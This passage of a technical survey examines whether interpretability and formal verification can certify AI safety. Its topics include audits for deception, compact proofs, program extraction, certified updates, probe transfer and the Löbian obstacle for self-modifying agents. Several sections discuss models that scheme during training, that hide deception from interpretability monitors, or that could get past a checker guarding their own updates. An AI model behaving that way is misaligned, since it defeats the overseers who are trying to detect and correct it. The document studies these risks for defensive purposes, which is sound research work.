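Nobody knows s for deception that a model develops by itself, because audits of planted flaws measure s only for those flaws. For self-developed deception, s could be low because the relevant feature is missing from the autoencoder, has an innocent label, or disappears when someone rephrases the prompt. The deception may also be a habit that doesn't pass through the lens's directions, or the model may have learned to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

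An interpretability audit that misses a deceptive circuit returns the same clean result as an audit of an honest model, whereas a sound verifier returns "unknown" when it can't prove or disprove a property.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asked how much of a model one would have to understand before concluding that it contains no deception. One commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. One reply was that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information in the exact values of its features, so information could get through even if every feature's label looked harmless. Another commenter put current understanding far below 99.9% and knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small part of a model it described.

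### Amodei, Nanda and the value of partial evidence

Amodei argues for urgent investment in interpretability, partly because a model's outputs are weak evidence against deception, since a deceptive model would also produce reassuring ones. He compares judging a model by its outputs to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, and he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore asks for more research and for rules that make companies disclose how they test their models. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, which he thinks could give interpretability another year or two to mature. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

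Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to reliable safeguards. He now thinks that people who argued this saw the flaws in behavioural tests but overlooked equally serious ones in interpretability. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current line of research will reach it for superintelligent systems. He makes an exception for what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, which he doesn't feel able to predict.

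Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A method could detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, and still fall far short of 99.9%. Nanda also corrected his essay after noticing that Amodei hadn't claimed interpretability was the only path.

Nanda wants interpretability to be one layer among several, alongside methods such as having a second model read the first model's written reasoning and questioning many copies of a model to look for inconsistencies. If two monitors each miss 10% of deceptive acts and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same acts, the second monitor adds nothing. Interpretability is valuable here because it uses different evidence from the other layers, so its mistakes may differ from theirs.

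Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, in an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either. He seems to be right about formal verification at present, because nobody can formally specify what it means for a system not to be deceptive.

Barez and colleagues question a different step in the argument. In their survey, they describe many researchers' assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as "largely untested". They ask whether a method helps with a safety task and whether people could have done the task equally well without it. Sparse autoencoders failed that comparison on harmful requests, and the 2025 audit did not settle whether its task could have been done equally well without interpretability. The blackmail experiment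 is stronger evidence for interpretability, because output tests alone had given no sign of what the model would do once it stopped treating the scenario as a test.

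## Using interpretability to build proofs, and proofs to test interpretability

Researchers who understand how a network reaches its answers can sometimes write a much shorter proof about it. They can also use a verifier to test whether an explanation of a network still matches it on inputs nobody has tried. Both ideas have worked, though so far only on tiny networks or single layers of small language models.

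### Short proofs about finding the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP. On average the models were right for 99.92% of inputs. The researchers wanted theorems of the form

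$$\text{accuracy}(M) \ge b,$$

where the accuracy of a model M is the share of all possible inputs that it answers correctly.

The obvious proof is to run the model on every input. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four numbers, which is manageable, but each extra number multiplies the total by 64. For sequences of twenty numbers, the proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

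To find a shorter proof, they worked out how one of the models does the task, then confirmed that the others do it the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In a hard case such as 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the rest.

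Because the head outputs a weighted average, many inputs don't need checking. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the model must answer 40 for the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12 if it answers 40 for every sequence that ends in 12, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one other value, either 5 or 9. Roughly, a mixture of 5 and 9 can't interfere with the correct answer more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers, and the number of those combinations is on the order of 64³ however long the sequence is.

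They wrote 102 proof strategies in all, most of them variations on an even shorter proof that doesn't check every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
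| Check only pairs, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The next reduction in computation is only sixteenfold and loses another 25 points. Whenever the researchers skip a calculation, they have to assume the worst about its result, and those assumptions can be inconsistent with one another.

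The averaging trick removes some of the inconsistency. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while another contributes about 0 when y = 1 and about 10 when y = 2, give or take 1. The true minimum of the sum is 9. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because each part is minimised at a different y. But if one knows that the second part depends mostly on y, one can move its average for each y into the first part, which then totals 10 for either y. Only the variation of up to 1 is left to minimise separately, so the bound rises to 9. Knowing where to apply this trick takes some understanding of the model, and it doubled the accuracy that the shortest proofs could establish.

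The three-number strategy saves a great deal of computing time on longer sequences. The researchers trained another 604 models and used the strategy to prove average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. None of the proofs took more than two minutes.

Gross and colleagues proved that the lower bound each strategy computes never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. If they have misunderstood the model, they get a low bound rather than a false theorem. This makes the bound a useful test of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Among proofs that simplified the attention head in the same way, the bounds were generally tighter for models that fitted the simplified description better.

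These theorems are still about an average. A proved accuracy of 95.31% leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproved, and an adversary would choose from those.

### Small errors that add up

The researchers' explanation of the attention head keeps the main pattern in the weights and treats the rest as noise. The noise is small, but nobody knows how noise in different parts of the model combines, so a proof has to allow for the worst combination.

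Suppose fifty parts each add an error of 0.02, in an unknown direction. If the directions are independent and random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.02 × √50, or 0.14. If they all point the same way, the total is 1, and a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for that.

Gross and colleagues ran into this even with a single attention head, whose scores come from multiplying several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices first, but the short proof was supposed to save that computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network cancel. If so, deeper networks will be much harder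 to verify, because errors can combine in more places.

The models also lacked MLPs, which perform much of the computation in a language model. The researchers couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof that dealt with copying, and they say the proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the models. The result is best read as evidence that understanding a model can shorten a proof about it, on a task where people could understand nearly everything.

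### Extracting a program and proving that instead

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid proofs about networks altogether by turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2024) tested this approach with an automatic method called MIPS. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

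1. Train the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a batch of test examples.
2. Simplify its weights in ways that preserve its behaviour.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that describe how the network moves between clusters, and write them as a Python program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. These represented two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. If the next digits of the two numbers are s and t, and c is the carry so far, the extracted program computes

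$$\text{digit} = c \oplus s \oplus t, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } c+s+t > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method children learn at school, in binary.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30 from examples of the inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Because Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, all 30 of MIPS's failures were in extracting the program. MIPS succeeded at addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it failed at tracking the largest number seen so far. Some networks' hidden states were too noisy to sort cleanly into clusters. Others, such as the one for finding the most frequent number in a list, stored information as a continuous quantity, so their hidden states didn't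 form clusters.

The researchers then translated the addition program into Dafny, added annotations by hand, and proved it correct. The published theorem covers only the addition of two 10-bit numbers and drops any carry beyond the tenth bit, so 1023 + 1 gives 0. In his 2023 talk, however, Tegmark said the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever". There are only about a million pairs of 10-bit numbers, so a computer could have tested them all in moments. The demonstration didn't settle anything that testing couldn't, but it matters because the method might extend to cases where testing everything is impossible.

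The theorem is also about the program and not the network. If the developer discards the network and runs the program, this doesn't matter, although anything the extraction missed is lost. If the network stays in use, somebody has to prove that it matches the program P:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad |f(x)-P(x)| \le \delta.$$

When the network's output is rounded to the nearest whole number, any δ below 0.5 is enough. Agreement on test examples doesn't prove such a bound. The researchers tested networks on batches of 65,536 random examples. By the 3/n rule, an error-free batch is still consistent with an error rate of about 5 in 100,000, or 48 of the million pairs.

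The missing proof for the addition network might be quite short. Someone could draw a small box around each of the four clusters and use a verifier to check that, from every point in a box, each of the four possible pairs of digits moves the hidden state into the correct next box and gives an output that rounds correctly. If all sixteen combinations of box and digit pair pass and the network starts in the right box, it adds numbers of any length correctly, as Tegmark claimed. Michaud and colleagues didn't attempt this proof, which would depend on the network having only a handful of distinct states.

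Extraction has probably not got far beyond toy tasks since then. Michaud and colleagues left transformers and larger networks for later work. Tegmark was still recommending the approach in November 2025, but the success rates he gave weren't for extraction. Discouraging evidence also comes from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted. If researchers can't explain a network of that size, they are unlikely to convert a language model into a program that people can verify.

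### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, proposes to keep the explanation but drop the requirement for a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this as a way to combine interpretability with verification. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical argument that yields an estimate, which people can revise when they find further arguments. It treats quantities as independent until someone shows that they are connected, so the fifty errors of 0.02 would add up to about 0.14 rather than 1.

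*Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* gives a simple example. Suppose someone wants the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before they calculate any roots, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, so calculating it changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. The estimate is exact after all twenty calculations, but until then it is a reasonable guess with no guarantee.

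To compare explanations, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has one bit. The total surprise of an explanation is

$$\text{surprise of the facts it relies on} \;+\; \text{surprise that remains once they are known}.$$

Lower is better. Imagine a circuit that takes eight bits and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

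- With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, and the total is 256 bits.
- Suppose the last gate turns out to be an OR gate, when it could equally have been an AND gate. That fact costs 1 bit. If the gate's two inputs are independent and each is TRUE half the time, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four, so 256 TRUEs in a row still have a surprise of about 106 bits. The total is 107.
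- Suppose one of the gate's inputs also turns out to be the negation of the other, because of a connection that could have gone to any of 16 wires. That costs 4 bits. The output now has to be TRUE, so nothing surprising remains, and the total is 5.

These totals depend on what one treats as chance, such as the 16 possible wires. The method still shows why some valid proofs explain little. Checking all 256 inputs of the circuit would leave each TRUE output as a coincidence, so the total would still be 256 bits. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call such an exhaustive proof a valid but bad explanation.

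The Alignment Research Center also uses surprise to define full understanding of a network. Training selects one set of weights from a vast number, and one can measure that selection in bits too. An explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. Training would then account for everything surprising about the network.

### Competing with random samples

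Estimating the probability of a behaviour could be valuable for safety when the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests. An explanation of how the behaviour would come about might allow an estimate without observing it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has therefore adopted a more measurable goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. ARC's methods should estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presents the underlying conjecture that anything one can estimate from random samples can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure. He also reports that methods using the network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur.

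The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates for wide networks with random weights that are more accurate than sampling, without running the network. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. That step matters most because random networks have had no chance to learn anything dangerous. There has been some progress on trained networks with two layers, but ARC says in *AlgZoo* that even matching random sampling on one trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

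Even a good method of this kind would give up soundness. Suppose a model does something harmful only when 20 internal signals are all on, and each is on half the time. An estimate that treats the signals as independent would put the harmful behavior at about one in a million inputs. If all 20 are actually copies of one signal, it happens on half of inputs, and the estimate stays too low by a factor of about 500,000 until someone finds an argument that reveals the copying.

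*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related worry about scheming, where a model behaves well in training in order to pursue another aim later. Scheming may not affect the model's performance in training, so a search for explanations of that performance could miss it. Explaining everything else the model does would take far too much effort, so the search would somehow have to include scheming while ignoring other details that don't affect performance. An ARC researcher replied that the group had much clearer answers to such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but didn't know whether the critic would find them more comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director calls the whole agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems about right.

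### Using a verifier to test explanations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate part of a model using features that people can read, and researchers usually judge how well the approximation matches the model on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the match holds when the wording changes slightly. They used nine of these tools on five families of models and measured how much an attack could change the 20 most active features for a chosen word.

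They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before the chosen one, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives the Jaccard index, averaged over each model's layers. The index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list, so 1 means the lists are identical. For two lists of 20, 0.5 means about 13 shared features and 0.13 means between four and five.

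| Model | Tool | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
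| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures come from a somewhat harsher test than rewording alone. For each sentence, the researchers searched a box around its paraphrases' activations for the point that changed the features most. In their main example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the paraphrase only changes "someone" to "somebody". The search found a point at which all four features about biology dropped out of the top eight. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have missed the warning, but there may not be an actual sentence that produces those activations.

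### What δ-equivalence guarantees

An attack can't rule out a worse case, so Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier. They call a tool δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if, for every h in H,

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{(autoencoder)}, \qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{(transcoder)}.$$

Here SAE(h) and TC(h) are the tools' outputs, and the bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest difference in any single coordinate. The extracted addition program lacked this kind of match.

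To prove it, they treat the difference between the model and the tool as one combined network and bound its output. They start with a guess for δ, halve it whenever the proof succeeds and double it whenever it fails, then narrow the range in between. An attack gives a lower limit, so the smallest true δ must lie between that limit and the smallest δ they proved. The median search took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

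In layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's certified gap was typically below 1, which is about as much as the attacks changed the model's own activations. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median gap lay between 0.055 and 0.225 for single synonyms, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for rephrased sentences. The gaps grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still mean much. The lower limits from the attacks grew too, so looser verifier bounds don't fully explain the increase.

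They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a form of certified training, which reduced the median certified gap by about 90%. The remaining gap was still about 50, although a typical box extended only about 0.7 from its centre. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, about 14 at a time on ordinary sentences compared with 74 for the original. In a separate test of tiny changes, with boxes that extended only 0.01, retraining raised the median certified gap from about 11 to about 30, probably because the retrained autoencoder rebuilds ordinary activations slightly less accurately.

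Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box, so an auditor still couldn't rely on most of the list. The proofs still treat each layer separately.

A small δ doesn't show that the features mean anything, either. An autoencoder could have two features for each coordinate of h, ReLU(hᵢ) and ReLU(−hᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first gives back hᵢ exactly, so δ is 0 for every possible input, yet the features explain nothing. Requiring sparsity rules out this construction, but experiments are still needed to test whether a feature's label is accurate.

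Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the tool. GPT-2's predictions also change after some synonym swaps, and a faithful explanation of its computation should change when the computation does. The paraphrase tests can't separate the two causes. Repeating them with only paraphrases that leave the model's prediction unchanged would help, because a completely different list of features would then be harder to attribute to the model.

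## What happens when the system changes after it was checked

Every proof and explanation described so far applies to a system as it was when examined. Developers then give the model a memory, connect it to new tools and retrain it, and some researchers let AI systems rewrite their own code. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after the check, through new context, new training, self-modification or pressure from the check itself.

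### New context and memory

A language model that has just read a user's emails behaves differently from one that hasn't, even if their weights are the same. The emails are part of the input, so the function from text to probabilities hasn't changed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when an agent can rely on its future self, likewise treats anything an agent remembers as part of what it observes. A proof that covers every possible input therefore still holds when the agent gains new memories.

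Few proofs cover every input, though, and memory can carry a system outside the range that a proof does cover. The two-node network max(0, 2x + 1) never outputs more than 3 for x from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent stores each output and uses it as the next input. Starting from 0, it produces

$$0 \to 1 \to 3 \to 7.$$

The inputs 0 and 1 are within the theorem's range, but the next input is 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 7.

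The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) doesn't have this problem. Its bound covers every x from −1 to 1, and its outputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Every output is therefore a covered input, so the bound holds however long the loop runs. A guarantee about an agent with memory needs a similar proof that whatever the agent stores stays within the covered inputs.

This is much harder for a language model. Each of Wadhwa and colleagues' proofs covers one prompt, and adding a sentence from memory makes a new prompt. Tools also add web pages and messages that strangers wrote. Some agents even make new tools as they work. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as extending its own tools while it solves software problems. A proof about the network doesn't cover a program the network has just written, and by Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine what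 every such program does.

Proofs about the surrounding software are more likely to stay valid. A filter proven to allow only approved addresses still does so after the agent has read a million emails.

Interpretability has an advantage here, because a probe can run on every new context. But researchers estimated its error rates, such as its false-alarm rate, on old contexts, and those estimates can go out of date. The same can happen to a driverless car's estimated failure rate. By the 3/n rule, a car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this figure may stop holding if human drivers get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them. They think developers should assume that conditions will shift, especially since powerful AI will itself create new situations.

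### Certificates with a margin

New training changes the function, so the old certificate applies only if somebody can limit the change. Suppose the specification requires the output of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never to exceed 0.75. Branch and bound certified 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.25. If each update provably moves the output by at most 0.1 for every x in the range, then after k updates

$$f_k(x) \le 0.5 + 0.1k.$$

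The bound is 0.7 after two updates and 0.8 after three, so the certificate holds after two updates but not after a third. The third may still be harmless, since the changes could cancel out, but the developer has to run the verifier again. If the verifier now certifies a bound of 0.52, the new certificate covers the next two updates.

The 0.1 also has to be proved, because measuring the change on a sample of inputs doesn't rule out a larger change on other inputs. Suppose an update changes only the weights on the two units' outputs. For x in the range, one unit's output never exceeds 1 and the other's never exceeds 0.5. Changing each weight by up to 0.06 therefore moves the network's output by at most 0.06 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.09, which is within the 0.1. In a deep network, a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and the bound gets looser along the way.

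Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid counting updates. They certify a whole region of weights in advance and require the model to stay inside it. Let the example network have adjustable output weights a and b:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

For positive x, the output peaks at x = 0.5 or x = 1, where it equals 0.5a or a − 0.5b. If both weights, a and b, lie between 0.84 and 1.16, then 0.5a is at most 0.58 and a − 0.5b is at most 0.74, so every network with weights in that range meets the limit of 0.75. Suppose further training would change the weights to a = 1.3 and b = 0.9, which would let the output reach 0.85. The developer moves a back to 1.16, and the maximum falls to 0.71. The network meets the limit after any number of updates, provided the weights end up in the range.

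In general, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a connected region T around the current weights such that

$$\text{for every } \theta' \in T,\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta,$$

where φ measures how badly a model with weights θ′ does on input x with correct answer y. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it holds even if somebody chose the data maliciously.

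The developer wants the largest region, because the best weights for the new task may lie outside a small one. Finding the largest is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search among boxes and similar simple shapes. After several tasks, the weights must stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room for learning. In tests that included image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to several languages, the method matched or beat standard ways of preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks.

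*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It keeps a safety guarantee for the original task while the system learns other tasks. Its certificates use interval propagation, so the certified regions are smaller for deeper networks.

The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues is weaker than the one in the toy example because it limits only an average. A model could keep its 95% accuracy while its errors moved to the inputs that matter most. They also have to estimate the average from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

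A developer without such a region has to verify the new network again, but not necessarily from scratch. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the case splits from the old proof. For the example network, the verifier would start with x below 0 and x above 0 as separate cases. It still has to bound each case for the new weights, so reusing the splits saves time without weakening the result.

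*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that speeds up new proofs about an unchanged network when the property or the inputs change. The method stores combinations of active and inactive units that earlier runs ruled out. In the paper's example, the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) can't be active while ReLU(x) is inactive, and that stays true for any narrower range of x.

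### Whether probes and features survive training

Developers retrain large language models without any certificate of this kind. Whether interpretability tools still work afterwards is something researchers can test.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with about 7 to 32 billion weights. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model that the AI company DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

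The main test set, XSTest, contains safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one. This direction turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

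A probe can still work after such a turn because it measures how far an activation extends along one fixed direction. If the difference between safe and unsafe prompts turns by θ, its component along the old direction shrinks to cos θ of its original length, which is 87% at 30°. For the distilled models, rotation alone would have left 82–86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88–98%.

This is good evidence that probes can outlast ordinary retraining, but part of what they still detect is alarming language. The probes flagged 29–42% of the prompts from other sources that sounded harmful but weren't. They beat a classifier that uses only the words by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the other set. The old alarm threshold may also need adjusting, since AUROC doesn't measure whether it still works. Tsatsos didn't test models trained by reinforcement learning alone,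 because the available ones had barely changed from their base models.

The evidence for sparse autoencoders is more mixed. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the model's predictive performance, nearly as much as the 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. For an early Gemma model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A 2026 study of other models found that base features stayed relevant after chat training but activated in different patterns. A feature label that was accurate for the base model may therefore be wrong after chat training.

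Changing the base model is a bigger problem for probes. Directions that detected the planted backdoor in one model also worked on models from the same base that had different hidden goals, but not on models built from another base. Retesting a probe takes only a few hundred labelled examples, so developers can do it for every release.

### An invariant for every future version

An AI that rewrites itself may go through thousands of versions, some of which may be too complicated for people to inspect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that, for an agent, building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same over time, so both need the same kind of proof.

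An inductive invariant can cover every future version at once. It is a property I of the system's state s that is true at the start and that every permitted update preserves:

$$I(s_0), \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(s)\Rightarrow I(s') \ \text{ for every permitted update } s\to s'.$$

The invariant I then holds for every later version, and if I implies safety, they are all safe. "The weights are in the certified box" is such an invariant, because the weights start in the box and the developer moves them back into it after every update.

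A property can be true at the start without being an invariant. Suppose a purchasing agent must never spend more than £100 at a time. "This version never spends more than £100 at a time" might be true of version 1, but version 1 could install a version 2 that spends £1,000. A stronger property would also require that the agent install only versions with a checked proof of this same stronger property. Then an update can't remove the limit, provided the agent can't get around the check.

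### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof-searching program, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores how well things are expected to go.

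1. The problem solver deals with the environment while the proof searcher runs.
2. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current software.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

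If the machine keeps its current software, it also keeps searching for something better. A rewrite therefore has to have a higher expected benefit than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The proof doesn't show that the rewrite is safe unless the utility function captures safety, and it is only as reliable as the axioms about the environment, which are a world model.

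The machine also has to ignore every useful change that it can't prove is useful. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a new search tool will help a coding agent, because that depends on how the underlying model uses it.

### The Löbian obstacle

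Even a machine that is good at proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent A does something only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter agent, B, that follows the same rule in the same system. If A could predict what B will do, B would hardly be smarter, so A has to approve B's actions in general rather than one by one. □φ means "T proves φ". A reasons as follows.

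1. From B's code, A proves that if B takes an action a, then □Safe(a).
2. A wants to conclude that if B takes the action a, then Safe(a).
3. To get from one to the other, A needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which means that if T proves the action safe, it is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

A can therefore approve only actions that it could have proved safe without B, so it can't rely on B to discover new ones.

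To prove Löb's theorem, suppose T proves □φ → φ. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The rest of the argument works inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves φ. By the supposition, φ is then true. So if T proves L, then φ, which is what L states. T therefore proves L, and hence φ.

If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* summarizes the result, a proof system can't prove that its proof of a statement would be right unless it can already prove the statement. B's proofs may still be right, but A can't establish this in T.

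Giving A a stronger system helps for a limited number of generations. If A has an extra axiom that T's proofs are correct, it can approve a successor that uses T. But the successor lacks the axiom and can approve only something weaker than itself. With ten such axioms, each stating that proofs in the system below it are correct, A can start a chain of ten generations, each with a weaker logic than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but these have strange side effects. In one, the agent believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

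The obstacle also arises outside self-modifying AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They prove that one idealised agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects utility, so a plan that includes self-modification is no better than a plan without it that produces the same behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole future policy in one step and never has to trust a later decision. A second proof lets the agent decide step by step, but assumes that its separate decisions won't work against each other, an assumption they call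 "bold and unjustifiable". They present these results as sketches. Stable goals also aren't necessarily good, since an agent with a harmful goal might have no reason to change it.

### Why a fixed external checker avoids the problem

The obstacle arises because A has to approve B using its own logic. A developer can instead have a checker outside the system approve B.

1. The current version writes a successor and a proof that the successor meets the specification.
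2. The checker examines that proof.
3. If it accepts the proof, separate software installs the successor. If not, the current version stays.
4. No version can alter the checker, the specification or the installation software.

The checker only has to check the steps of the submitted proof, not prove that everything T proves is true. People still have to assume that the checker and T are sound, as they do with Lean, but the assumption is the same for every successor, so successors don't need progressively weaker logics.

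If the successor chooses actions by finding proofs, proving a general theorem that all those actions will be safe would bring the obstacle back. A gatekeeper avoids this by checking the proof for each action separately. The developer then just has to prove that the successor can act only through the gatekeeper. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

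The drawback is that the system can't improve its own checker or adopt stronger axioms, so people have to make those changes. They also have to protect the checker, since it is useless if the AI can write to the disk that stores it. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, which restrict changes to other contracts, are meant to provide this kind of protection.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

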